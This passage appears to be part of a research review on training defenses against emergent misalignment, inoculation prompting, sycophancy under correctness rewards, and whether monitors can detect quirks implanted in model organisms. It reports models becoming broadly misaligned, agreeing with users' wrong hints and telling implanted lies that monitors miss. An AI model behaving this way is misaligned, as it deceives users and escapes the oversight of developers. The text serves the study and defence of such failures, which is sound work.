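For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers agree with the user, compared with 20% of the wrong ones. The model then agrees with the user 50% of the time. If a training step that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and that of each wrong answer by 0.9, the rate of agreement will rise to 0.5×1.1×0.8 + 0.5×0.9×0.2 = 53%.

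Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. They estimated how training would change the influence of wrong hints on the model, and their estimates closely followed the measured change. Developers could use the same calculation to track known traits while training a model on an auxiliary task. For a trait measured from activations, the formula is simple only if the relevant direction stays fixed. The researchers ensured this by freezing the layers up to the point where they read the activations.

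### Limiting the spread

Developers can sometimes stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait without removing the data that shows it. In inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then omit that instruction when people use the model. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The researchers think this works because the instruction already makes the model more likely to answer in Spanish, so training changes its general behaviour less.

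Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating and unpopular tastes. Early results suggest that this technique, called inoculation, also limits subliminal learning. However, some prompts can still bring out the misconduct. For example, a model inoculated while learning to write insecure code could still become broadly misaligned when its instructions said that it writes insecure code. Developers would need to test their monitors under such prompts as well as the usual one.

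*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several other methods. One adds a persona vector to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to shift towards the trait to fit the data. Another penalises departures from the original model's probabilities, much like the KL term used in training against probes. Both reduced misalignment by about 95%, but the penalty made it hard for the model to learn tasks that require behaviour very different from the original model's. The paper recommends mixing in carefully chosen safety examples instead. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that stopping training early usually avoided misalignment while keeping more than 90% of task performance.

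Developers may also be able to repair the model afterwards. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for only 35 steps, which reduced its rate of misconduct to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason for caution. Its models also seemed to recover quickly, but most of that effect came from differences in the length of the training answers.

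### Can a monitor read an implanted trait?

Two models can behave alike and still differ in how easy they are to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave unusually. Theirs stated false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in conversations about the military. They trained 61 small models using seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

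They then used activation oracles to compare each model's activations with those of the model it came from. With the oracles, a language model acting as investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also trained students on these models' answers, using a different base model to avoid subliminal learning. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the investigator identified the students' quirks only 16.3% of the time, and 5.6% of the time when the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO.

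So the training method can have a large effect on what a monitor can read, as the proposal for auxiliary tasks requires, but it is hard to know which choices help. Mixing in an equal amount of data that didn't concern the quirk made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed between quirks and between base models.

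The models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless, so the figures may not apply to deception in larger models. But the results cast doubt on tests that use a single kind of model organism. Narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually strong mark on a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this mark was detectable even among the much larger changes that turn a base model into a chat model. If developers tested an auxiliary task only on models narrowly trained to lie, the lies might be easy to detect because of how they were implanted. To learn whether the auxiliary task helped, developers would have to implant the same lies in several ways, match how often the models tell them, and compare newly trained probes with and without the task.
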